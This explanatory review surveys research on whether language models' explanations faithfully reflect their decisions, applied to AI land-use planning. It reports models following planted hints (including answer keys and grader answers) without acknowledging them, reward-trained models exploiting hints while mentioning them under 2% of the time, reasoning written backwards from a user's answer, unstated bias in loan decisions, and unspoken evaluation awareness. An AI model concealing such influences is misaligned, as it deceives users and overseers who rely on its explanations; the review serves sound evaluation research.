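*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of refused requests, found that an incomplete reason can do harm. In one example, a family applying for American public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it under the federal rules. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are too high but doesn't mention the home. If the family spends down its assets and applies again, it is refused because of the home.

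Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules, three of them for public benefits. In six, when a refusal had several reasons, addressing only one almost never reversed the decision. Arunkumar V then tested how well 20 language models explained such decisions. The five strongest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Smaller models did much worse, though asking them to list every rule that applied usually helped.

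In these cases the rules made the decision and the model only explained it, so the study does not test whether models explain their own choices faithfully. It does suggest that planning officials would do better to ask for every fact that would have been enough to put the park on A than to ask why it is there.

### Planted hints

Most of the evidence that self-explanations leave things out comes from experiments in which researchers add the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a biasing cue to a question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cue shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In another task, they added weak evidence about two people to an ambiguous question, and the models could then cite that evidence to justify a choice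 that was really based on a stereotype. Matton and colleagues took their questions on social bias from this task.

Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic tested two that were. The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young (2026) summarises the main results in *Lie to Me*, which describes a larger version of the experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

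Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with public weights, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also depended on the kind of hint.

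| What the prompt contained | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| A statement that the model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often are also the two most likely to appear in planning. A planner that revises its work sees its own earlier draft, and a brief may well mention the site that a developer or senior official prefers. The exam questions don't show how often a planner would follow such a cue, but it would be unwise to expect the notes beside the plots to mention it.

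The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. Judging the same answers with a method that searched for key phrases before consulting other models raised the overall acknowledgement rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test but 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

Which text people read also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A resident who sees only the finished plan and its notes is like someone who reads only the final answers.

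### Influences nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and a planning office might reasonably object that its briefs don't contain answer keys. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model mostly gave the same answer to both questions and that answer matched its general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type.

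Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India was further south than a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was further south than the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its argument was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable by itself, and only comparing the answers shows that the model was not following either argument.

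Such contradictions were fairly rare, at 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Arcuschin and colleagues set strict criteria, so the true rates may be higher. They also acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, so a model could contradict itself without having settled on its answer beforehand. The test would be easy to repeat in planning by asking a model whether A is a better site for a park than B, then whether B is better than A, and comparing the answers and the reasons.

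*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to public decisions, testing seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. The researchers used a language model to generate features that might matter, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature. They reported a feature as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

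In the loan task, the researchers added one sentence about an applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Both explanations mentioned the debts, so a reader who checked the facts would have found no error.

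These effects are small, mostly 3 to 5 points in the hiring task, so a reader could not detect one in a single plan. More encouragingly, the model openly cited the feature in 83% of the model-feature combinations in the study's tables with no reported hidden influence.

### Explanations that help people predict

All these experiments test for omissions, but people might still learn a good deal about how the model decides from an explanation that leaves something out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

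In their experiment, a model answers a yes-or-no question about, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question. It makes one prediction with the explanation and one without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

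Gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the land-use example, the observer might have to predict whether the park would stay on A if the older residents lived near B. If the observer predicted 70 of 100 such cases correctly without the explanations and 80 with them, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in each pair described real cases that differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the observers, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of their mistakes.

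Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would have done as well, by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The difference was consistent across all five families, and they take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. It is at least as important that explanations from a model that had not made the decision gave about nine tenths of the benefit. A clear account of why someone might put the park on A would help residents anticipate the planner's other choices almost as well as the planner's own account, provided the planner decides in a fairly ordinary way.

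Explanations can also mislead. Between 6% and 15% of the time, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. That is discouraging for planning, where many choices weigh one group's interests against another's.

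Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations help observers, both people and language models, predict a model's behaviour. Explanations written before the answer raised a weaker observer's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average but a stronger one's by only 15, since the stronger one already predicted well without them. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much.

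### Asking a model for its weights

Another encouraging result comes from choices among options with several attributes, which is roughly what choosing a site involves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 made-up clients. One client was buying a flat, another a refrigerator, and so on. Each client had five random weights between −100 and 100, for such things as ceiling height or natural light, and preferred the option with the higher total

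Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ω<sub>*i*</sub> · *o<sub>i</sub>*

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on attribute *i* and ω<sub>*i*</sub> the client's weight. The models saw 50 choices per client but never the weights. Because the weights were random, a client was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used these to work out their actual weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Guessing does not explain these results, because before the training, GPT-4o's stated weights had a correlation of only 0.10 with the weights it later learned.

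The models also got better with practice. After seeing correct reports for half of the clients, they reached about 0.75 on the other half. The practice improved their reports about weights that nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The researchers do not claim that the models introspect, since training a preference into a model might also train it to describe itself that way.

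With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. Even so, a council could ask a planner how much a household near a park counts compared with one near a school, and then check the reply. In the district with three plots, a planner that works from the household totals and puts the park on A must give parks a weight above 1.8. If it reports a weight of 1.2, either the report is wrong or something other than the totals determined where the park went. The council could find out which by changing the household figures step by step and noting the figures at which the park moves.

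### Why both sets of results can hold

A model's explanations can leave out three quarters of the hints it follows and still help observers predict it, because the two findings concern different cases. Take the 100 predictions from the earlier example, of which observers got 80 right with the explanations. Among the 20 they got wrong, there could be eight in which the prompt mentioned a developer's favourite plot and the planner chose it, but its explanation left out the developer's influence. The explanations would still correct a third of the mistakes observers would otherwise make.

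The rates also have different denominators. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, it contradicted itself in 0.04% of all pairs, most of which contained nothing to mislead it.

Plunkett and colleagues also note that experiments with hints test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, while their own tests how well it can report one when asked about it by name. A planner might leave a developer's preference out of its notes and still give a roughly accurate answer to a direct question about it. No one seems to have tested the same model on the same choices in both ways, which would be well worth doing.

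Which result matters more depends on what people want from the explanation. The work on prediction offers some reassurance to someone who wants to know how the planner will probably treat the next district, but not to someone who suspects that a particular interest has influenced the plan. Explanations can help people predict the planner's decisions well on average and still leave that interest out.

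### The dispute over measurement

Researchers disagree about which of these tests measures faithfulness, and some think none of them does. Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests work only on models whose answers are changed by the hints, so the tests have less to measure as models improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. Their concern about future models is reasonable, but as of early 2026, hints still changed the answers of the models Young tested in 20% to 45% of attempts, depending on the model.

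Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July, go further and argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations at all. They give three main objections to tests that change the input:

- The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Models react to trivial edits. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a test may mistake this for the effect of a fact.
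- Facts do not act independently, and a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. An edited prompt may also be so unnatural that the model behaves oddly.

Repeated runs answer the objection about chance, which applies to tests with one run per prompt. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question, and in the three-plot example 20 runs were enough to distinguish a count of 18 from a count of 6. Trivial edits may also change the count, so before concluding anything from the deletion of the older residents, we should also delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If that lowers the count from 18 to 7, the fall to 6 is not evidence that the older residents affected the model's choice.

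The point about facts that act together is harder to answer, as the case of two sufficient reasons shows. Researchers can change several features at once, but they can't test every combination. They have made more progress on the problem of unnatural prompts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) first write down which facts in a text depend on which others, so that when they change one fact, they also change everything that follows from it. A planning test would need to change related facts together in the same way. If the prompt no longer mentions older residents near A but still says that there is a care home there, the model could reasonably give the same answer as before.

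If a model ignores the input altogether, the test has arguably worked. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede this when they write that an explanation is not faithful if it cites certain facts and the answer stays the same without them, although a second sufficient reason could also keep the answer the same. They also claim that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. That claim is too strong, because the weights that models stated in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment were much more accurate than guesses.

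Their more troubling argument is that asking for an explanation may change the decision, as Cai and colleagues saw with simulated residents. An explained choice and an unexplained one may therefore be reached differently. A planning office can avoid this problem only by always asking for reasons in the same way and testing the planner that way too.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, and judge them by whether they lead to better decisions. This is sensible advice for a council, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so somebody still has to test for faithfulness. Because the paper reports no experiments and offers no replacement test, it is more useful as a list of controls that a good experiment needs.

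There is also some evidence that the different measures are not simply arbitrary. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on measures that alter the text a model works from. In 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and data, the models also improved on a measure that alters the network itself, though the size of the improvement varied widely. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) concludes that no one measure is enough for every task.

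### A test for land use

No model in these experiments had to choose a site or a land use. The tasks were exam questions, comparisons of places and dates, medical cases, moral dilemmas, applications for jobs, loans and university places, and consumer choices. The choice between flats is closest in form to choosing a site. Public housing is closest in subject, but rules determined the answer in that task. Because explanations omitted influences across these different tasks, explanations of land-use choices will probably omit some too, though the rate could be higher or lower.

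A land-use test would not be difficult. One could run Zhou and Jin's prompt for Huilongguan 20 times, then, for each of the 42 vacant plots, change the fact behind the most common reason given for that plot and run the prompt another 20 times, for a total of 860 runs. With 42 comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no stated reason mattered. A stricter threshold of 0.05/42, or roughly 0.001, guards against this, and a fall from 18 of the 20 runs to 6 would still pass it easily.

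The tester has to change the map as well as the written description. Because the plan must still meet the minimum numbers, a school that is no longer well placed on plot 2 has to go somewhere, and it may stay there if every other plot is worse. The tester should make sure that a better site is available. If the map and the text then show a main road along the edge of plot 2, and the model still puts the school there in 17 runs out of 20, "away from main roads" was probably not the reason for the original choice.

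## Testing explanations from the reasoning text and the model's internal activity

Changing the prompt can show that a stated reason had no effect on a plan, but it can't show what did produce the plan. Many current planners write long reasoning text before they choose, so researchers can also keep the prompt fixed, edit that text and see whether the choice changes. If they have access to the network, they can examine the numbers it computes as it runs.

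### Editing the reasoning text

Suppose a language model gets the prompt for the district with three plots and writes, "Older residents live near plot A. They can't walk far, so a park there would help them most." It then puts the park on A. Researchers could cut off the reasoning after its first sentence and ask for the plan immediately. They could also change "plot A" to "plot C" and let the model continue from there, or replace the whole text with dots. If the model still puts the park on A every time, its choice probably didn't depend on the text.

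These edits only make sense for text that comes before the choice. In "Plot 2: school (away from main roads)", the note in brackets comes after the choice it explains, so it cannot have influenced that choice, although it may influence the choices for later plots.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made edits of this kind to the reasoning of a language model with 175 billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. One question asked what percentage of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose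 4.67%.

The table shows five of the eight tests. The first two columns of figures show how often an edit changed the answer, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Test | Cutting the text | Inserting a mistake | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
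| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could already answer without reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved the score, so reasoning text can influence a choice without making it better.

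Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy above that of answers without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning did not come simply from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the models hiding information in the phrasing. On most of the tests, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning.

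The 2023 model was small and terse by current standards, but the method is still in use. *LIFT* (2025) includes a version of the cutting test that gives each step a score. If *q* is the question, *a* the answer and *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>* the steps of the reasoning, the score of step *i* is

ln *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*) − ln *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

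The score for step *i* is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when that step and everything after it are removed. Suppose the planner puts the park on A with a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning. If the probability was already 0.85 before it wrote anything, the first step scores ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, and the text mostly justifies a choice the model would have made anyway. If the probability was 0.30, the first step scores about 1.10, and the choice depended heavily on the text.

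If the model's choice stays the same after an edit to its reasoning, the result is harder to interpret than if the choice changes. The prompt still places the older residents near A, so the model may correct the mistake when "plot C" appears in its reasoning. Its answer would then stay the same even though it had used the edited text, but the test would count the text as ignored. Researchers can detect some of these cases by reading what the model writes after the edit.

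### Working notes and English sentences

How much a model's final answer depends on its reasoning text is partly determined by how people ask for the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting the reasoning changed the model's answer much more often when the question was broken into smaller ones than when the model used ordinary reasoning. A planning office could similarly ask which plots are away from main roads before it asks where the schools should go.

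Tests that cut the reasoning can also disagree with tests that plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases where a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, replaced the reasoning with three dots, left the hint in the prompt and asked again. If the answer changed, the paper counted the original reasoning as faithful because it had contributed to the answer. The paper therefore argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. But reasoning that contributed to an answer may still leave out the influence a reader most needs to know about.

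Even when the reasoning text contributes to the answer, the model may not need its full sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning for calculation tasks hardly changed performance. It also tested replacing the written numbers with special symbols that have no meaning to a reader. This worked slightly better than ordinary reasoning for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on a different task in which the symbols had to store larger numbers. In these tasks, the text seems to serve mainly to store intermediate results.

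*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a general account of why a model might need such storage. A language model computes each token in a separate round, and the tokens already written carry the state of the process from one round to the next. They can do this even if their meaning as English doesn't describe the process. In a land-use plan, a running count such as "schools: four of six" may affect later choices much more than a sentence about convenient access, though a reader would probably pay more attention to the sentence.

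### Mazes with reasoning that a program can check

It is hard to say whether a long passage of English reasoning is correct, let alone whether it produced the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to solve mazes and write their reasoning in an unambiguous notation. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of cells, some of them walls, and a plan is a series of moves from the start to the goal.

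The training data came from A\* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells to explore and gives each cell *n* the score

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start, and *h*(*n*) is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm takes the cell with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. It writes a line for every operation, and these lines together are called a trace. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds cell (1, 4) to the list and records that it is one step from the start (c1) and at least two from the goal (c2). A "close" line marks a cell as explored.

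Valmeekam and colleagues reduced the design of a small Qwen language model to about 380 million weights and trained it from scratch. One version learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. Another learned from 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. Each training example contained a maze, its A\* trace and a correct plan. After training, the models had to write a trace and then a plan for mazes they had not seen.

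A checking program replayed each trace line by line and rejected it if a step entered a wall, jumped to a cell that was not next to the last explored one, or explored a cell that was not on the list. It also rejected traces that never reached the goal or that led to a different plan from the one the model gave. Neither the trace nor the plan had to be the shortest possible.

The models sometimes gave a correct plan after writing an invalid search trace. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the Wilson model gave a correct plan in 79.9% of cases, and 2.3% of those plans had an invalid trace. The random-wall model gave a correct plan in 56.2% of cases, and 18.9% of those plans had an invalid trace. In a further experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 12% of correct plans had an invalid trace on mazes of ordinary difficulty, compared with 48% on mazes that needed longer searches than any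 in the training data.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained new models on the same mazes and correct plans, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. These swapped traces had the right form but no connection to the problem. A third kind of model learned from Wilson mazes and plans without traces. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on five kinds of maze. The first three have no loops, and the last two are open or cave-like.

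| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

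The models with swapped traces did about as well as those with correct ones, and sometimes much better, but none of their correct plans came with a valid trace. When they solved a maze, they wrote a long search that did not fit it and then gave the right path. Writing a trace clearly helps, because the model without traces solved only a tenth of the Wilson mazes. But a reader could not learn from the trace why the path turned left.

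This seems to conflict with Lanham and colleagues' result that dots do not help. The results probably differ because their model had never learned to work with dots, while the maze models had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples in which an irrelevant trace came before a correct plan.

With 50,000 training mazes, swapping a small share of the traces reduced the number of correct plans, but accuracy recovered as the share grew, and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. They also speculate that the intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt, bringing a problem closer to those the model has trained on, in which case the text would not need to make sense to people.

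They also gave the models a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans, as developers do with large reasoning models. The share of correct plans from the random-wall model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of those correct plans that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model also improved, but its traces stayed about 98% valid, so the decline is not inevitable. Still, anyone who trains a land-use planner only on its plans' scores should expect no improvement in its reasons, and should check whether they get worse.

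Trace length was no better as a guide. The rank correlation between the length of the Wilson model's traces and the length of the A\* searches was 0.98 on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on random-wall grids. When the researchers gave the model 100 grids whose start and goal lay in open space, it solved five and often wrote until it reached its length limit. A long rationale for a plan may mean that the problem was unfamiliar to the model, and it is not evidence of careful thought.

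### How far the maze results reach

The maze models are tiny, have not learned English and use a vocabulary of 944 symbols. For them, the meaning of "create" comes only from the training data, and the swapped data broke every link between that word and the maze. A large language model, by contrast, has learned from a huge amount of text how schools relate to main roads. When Lanham and colleagues changed a number in their model's algebra, the answer often changed too, so the content of ordinary reasoning can affect the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, a general language model about 20 times the size of their maze models, on the same three kinds of data, and the results were largely consistent. This makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of small models, though the larger model was still learning to write search traces rather than reasons in English.

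Their standard of validity is also very strict. A single illegal step invalidates a trace, even if the trace has thousands of symbols and the rest of it led to the plan. The 18.9% of correct plans with invalid traces therefore does not estimate how many plans did not depend on their traces. A valid trace might also accompany a plan that the network found in some other way, and a trace checker cannot detect this.

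The percentages do not carry over to planning, but the general lesson does. Neither a well-formed rationale nor better performance with reasoning shows that the rationale describes how the model chose. Valmeekam and colleagues say that intermediate text need not have an interpretable meaning, which allows that it sometimes does. They go further and suggest that any meaning people find there may be a coincidence of the training data. This is too sweeping for language models that reason in English, because a mistake planted in their reasoning often changes the result.

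They advise having a separate program or person check the solution. This suits the parts of a land-use plan that a program can count or measure, but a council can't use it to find out why two plans that pass every check put the clinic in different places.

### Traces people can read

The most useful reasoning traces may also be the hardest to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained question-answering language models on several kinds of trace and asked people to rate the traces. These included long, rambling texts from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those texts, explanations written after the fact, and correct traces generated by an algorithm.

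Training on the R1 texts produced the most accurate models, but people rated those texts lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness, and found them the most demanding and frustrating to read. The algorithm's traces got the best ratings but produced the smallest gains in accuracy. The summaries and explanations fell between the two on accuracy and were easier to follow than the original R1 texts.

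The traces differed in length and style as well as readability, so the study does not show that making a trace readable makes it less useful. The faithfulness ratings actually measure plausibility. But the result does mean that an office that chooses a planner for the quality of its plans cannot count on readable reasoning as well.

A summary would be easier to read than the long reasoning text, and some users have no alternative. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling intermediate text "thinking", notes that at least one company's commercial models show only a summary of it. But a summary raises a second question about faithfulness, because even if the full text influenced the plan, the summary may leave out the sentence that mattered.

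### Reasoning without written steps

A model can only reveal its reasoning in text if it does that reasoning in text, and newer models can do more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, connects this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *P*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)].

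A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were better at solving problems without written steps. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post from December, gives further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to solve problems without written steps.

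This means that the steps in a plan's written rationale are becoming less necessary for producing the plan. An older model might have needed to write out its counts to fit eight uses onto 42 plots, while a newer one might assign most of the plots before it writes anything, so its text could be largely a justification. The finding agrees with Lanham and colleagues' observation that more capable models depended less on their reasoning. However, a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes, so the finding is a reason to test a planner but does not show how any particular planner works.

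A simple test is to run the planner with and without reasoning text. Suppose it produces 20 plans for Huilongguan each way, and the most common use for each plot is the same in both batches on 39 of the 42 vacant plots. The text was then unnecessary for the usual choice on those 39 plots, however good its reasons. It may have changed the choice on the other three, unless two batches of plans with reasoning differ from each other by as much. The user must be able to turn off the model's reasoning, but does not need access to its internal activity.

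### Looking inside the network

When a model's written steps are missing or doubtful, researchers can try to find the actual steps in its internal activity. At every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, but certain patterns of activations, called features, respond to a particular concept such as rabbits or state capitals.

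Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute that uses features to imitate the network's computation, and recorded which features influenced which others as it produced an answer. They then weakened or strengthened a feature in the original model and checked whether the output changed as they expected from the trace. This check is essential because the substitute only approximates the original model.

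One of their cases shows the model planning ahead by selecting a line's last word first and then writing towards it. The model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green" and didn't rhyme.

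*What's the plan?* (2026) tested this in many models with simpler tools. It calls planning implicit when the plan exists only in the activations, and explicit when the model writes it out. It requires evidence of implicit planning to show that an early representation of the goal affects the final word, and that the words in between make that goal more likely. By adding a pattern of activity early on, the researchers could change which rhyme a model reached or which answer it gave to a question, so planning ahead is not limited to one Anthropic model.

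A language model planning land use could similarly settle on a park for plot A and then write sentences that lead to it. The verse experiments don't show that it does, but they do show that, contrary to a common assumption, a model can choose something before it appears in the text.

The clearest mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation is in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens.

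The explanation describes a correct way to get 95, but not the way the model got it. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately. A planner could likewise have learned to write "away from main roads" from planning documents, regardless of what leads it to choose a site.

In another case, the user asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and gave an answer they had worked out by hand. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. A brief that names a preferred site could lead a planner to work backwards from that site in the same way.

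Sometimes the hidden steps are sensible. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento. This is direct evidence that the intermediate step mattered, and one would hope to find a similar step behind a planner's choice of site.

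These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's internal activity for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic reported in its summary of the work that it could take a person several hours to understand that activity, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Translating activity into words

Newer tools are quicker but rougher. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include whatever information the activations contain.

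The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they revealed details such as a user's likely occupation when the conversation implied it. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they helped to show that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main cases with other methods. These checks were needed because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description of the model's activity can be as misleading as the model's own text.

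A correct description of the model's internal activity also shows only what information is present. Suppose the description mentions the developer's favourite site when the planner chooses plot A. The activity would represent that preference, like anything else in the prompt, even if it had no effect on the choice. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to weaken the part of the activity that represents the preference and see whether the choice changes.

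Another tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for individual concepts at intermediate stages of the computation. It measures how small changes in the activations at one stage would affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

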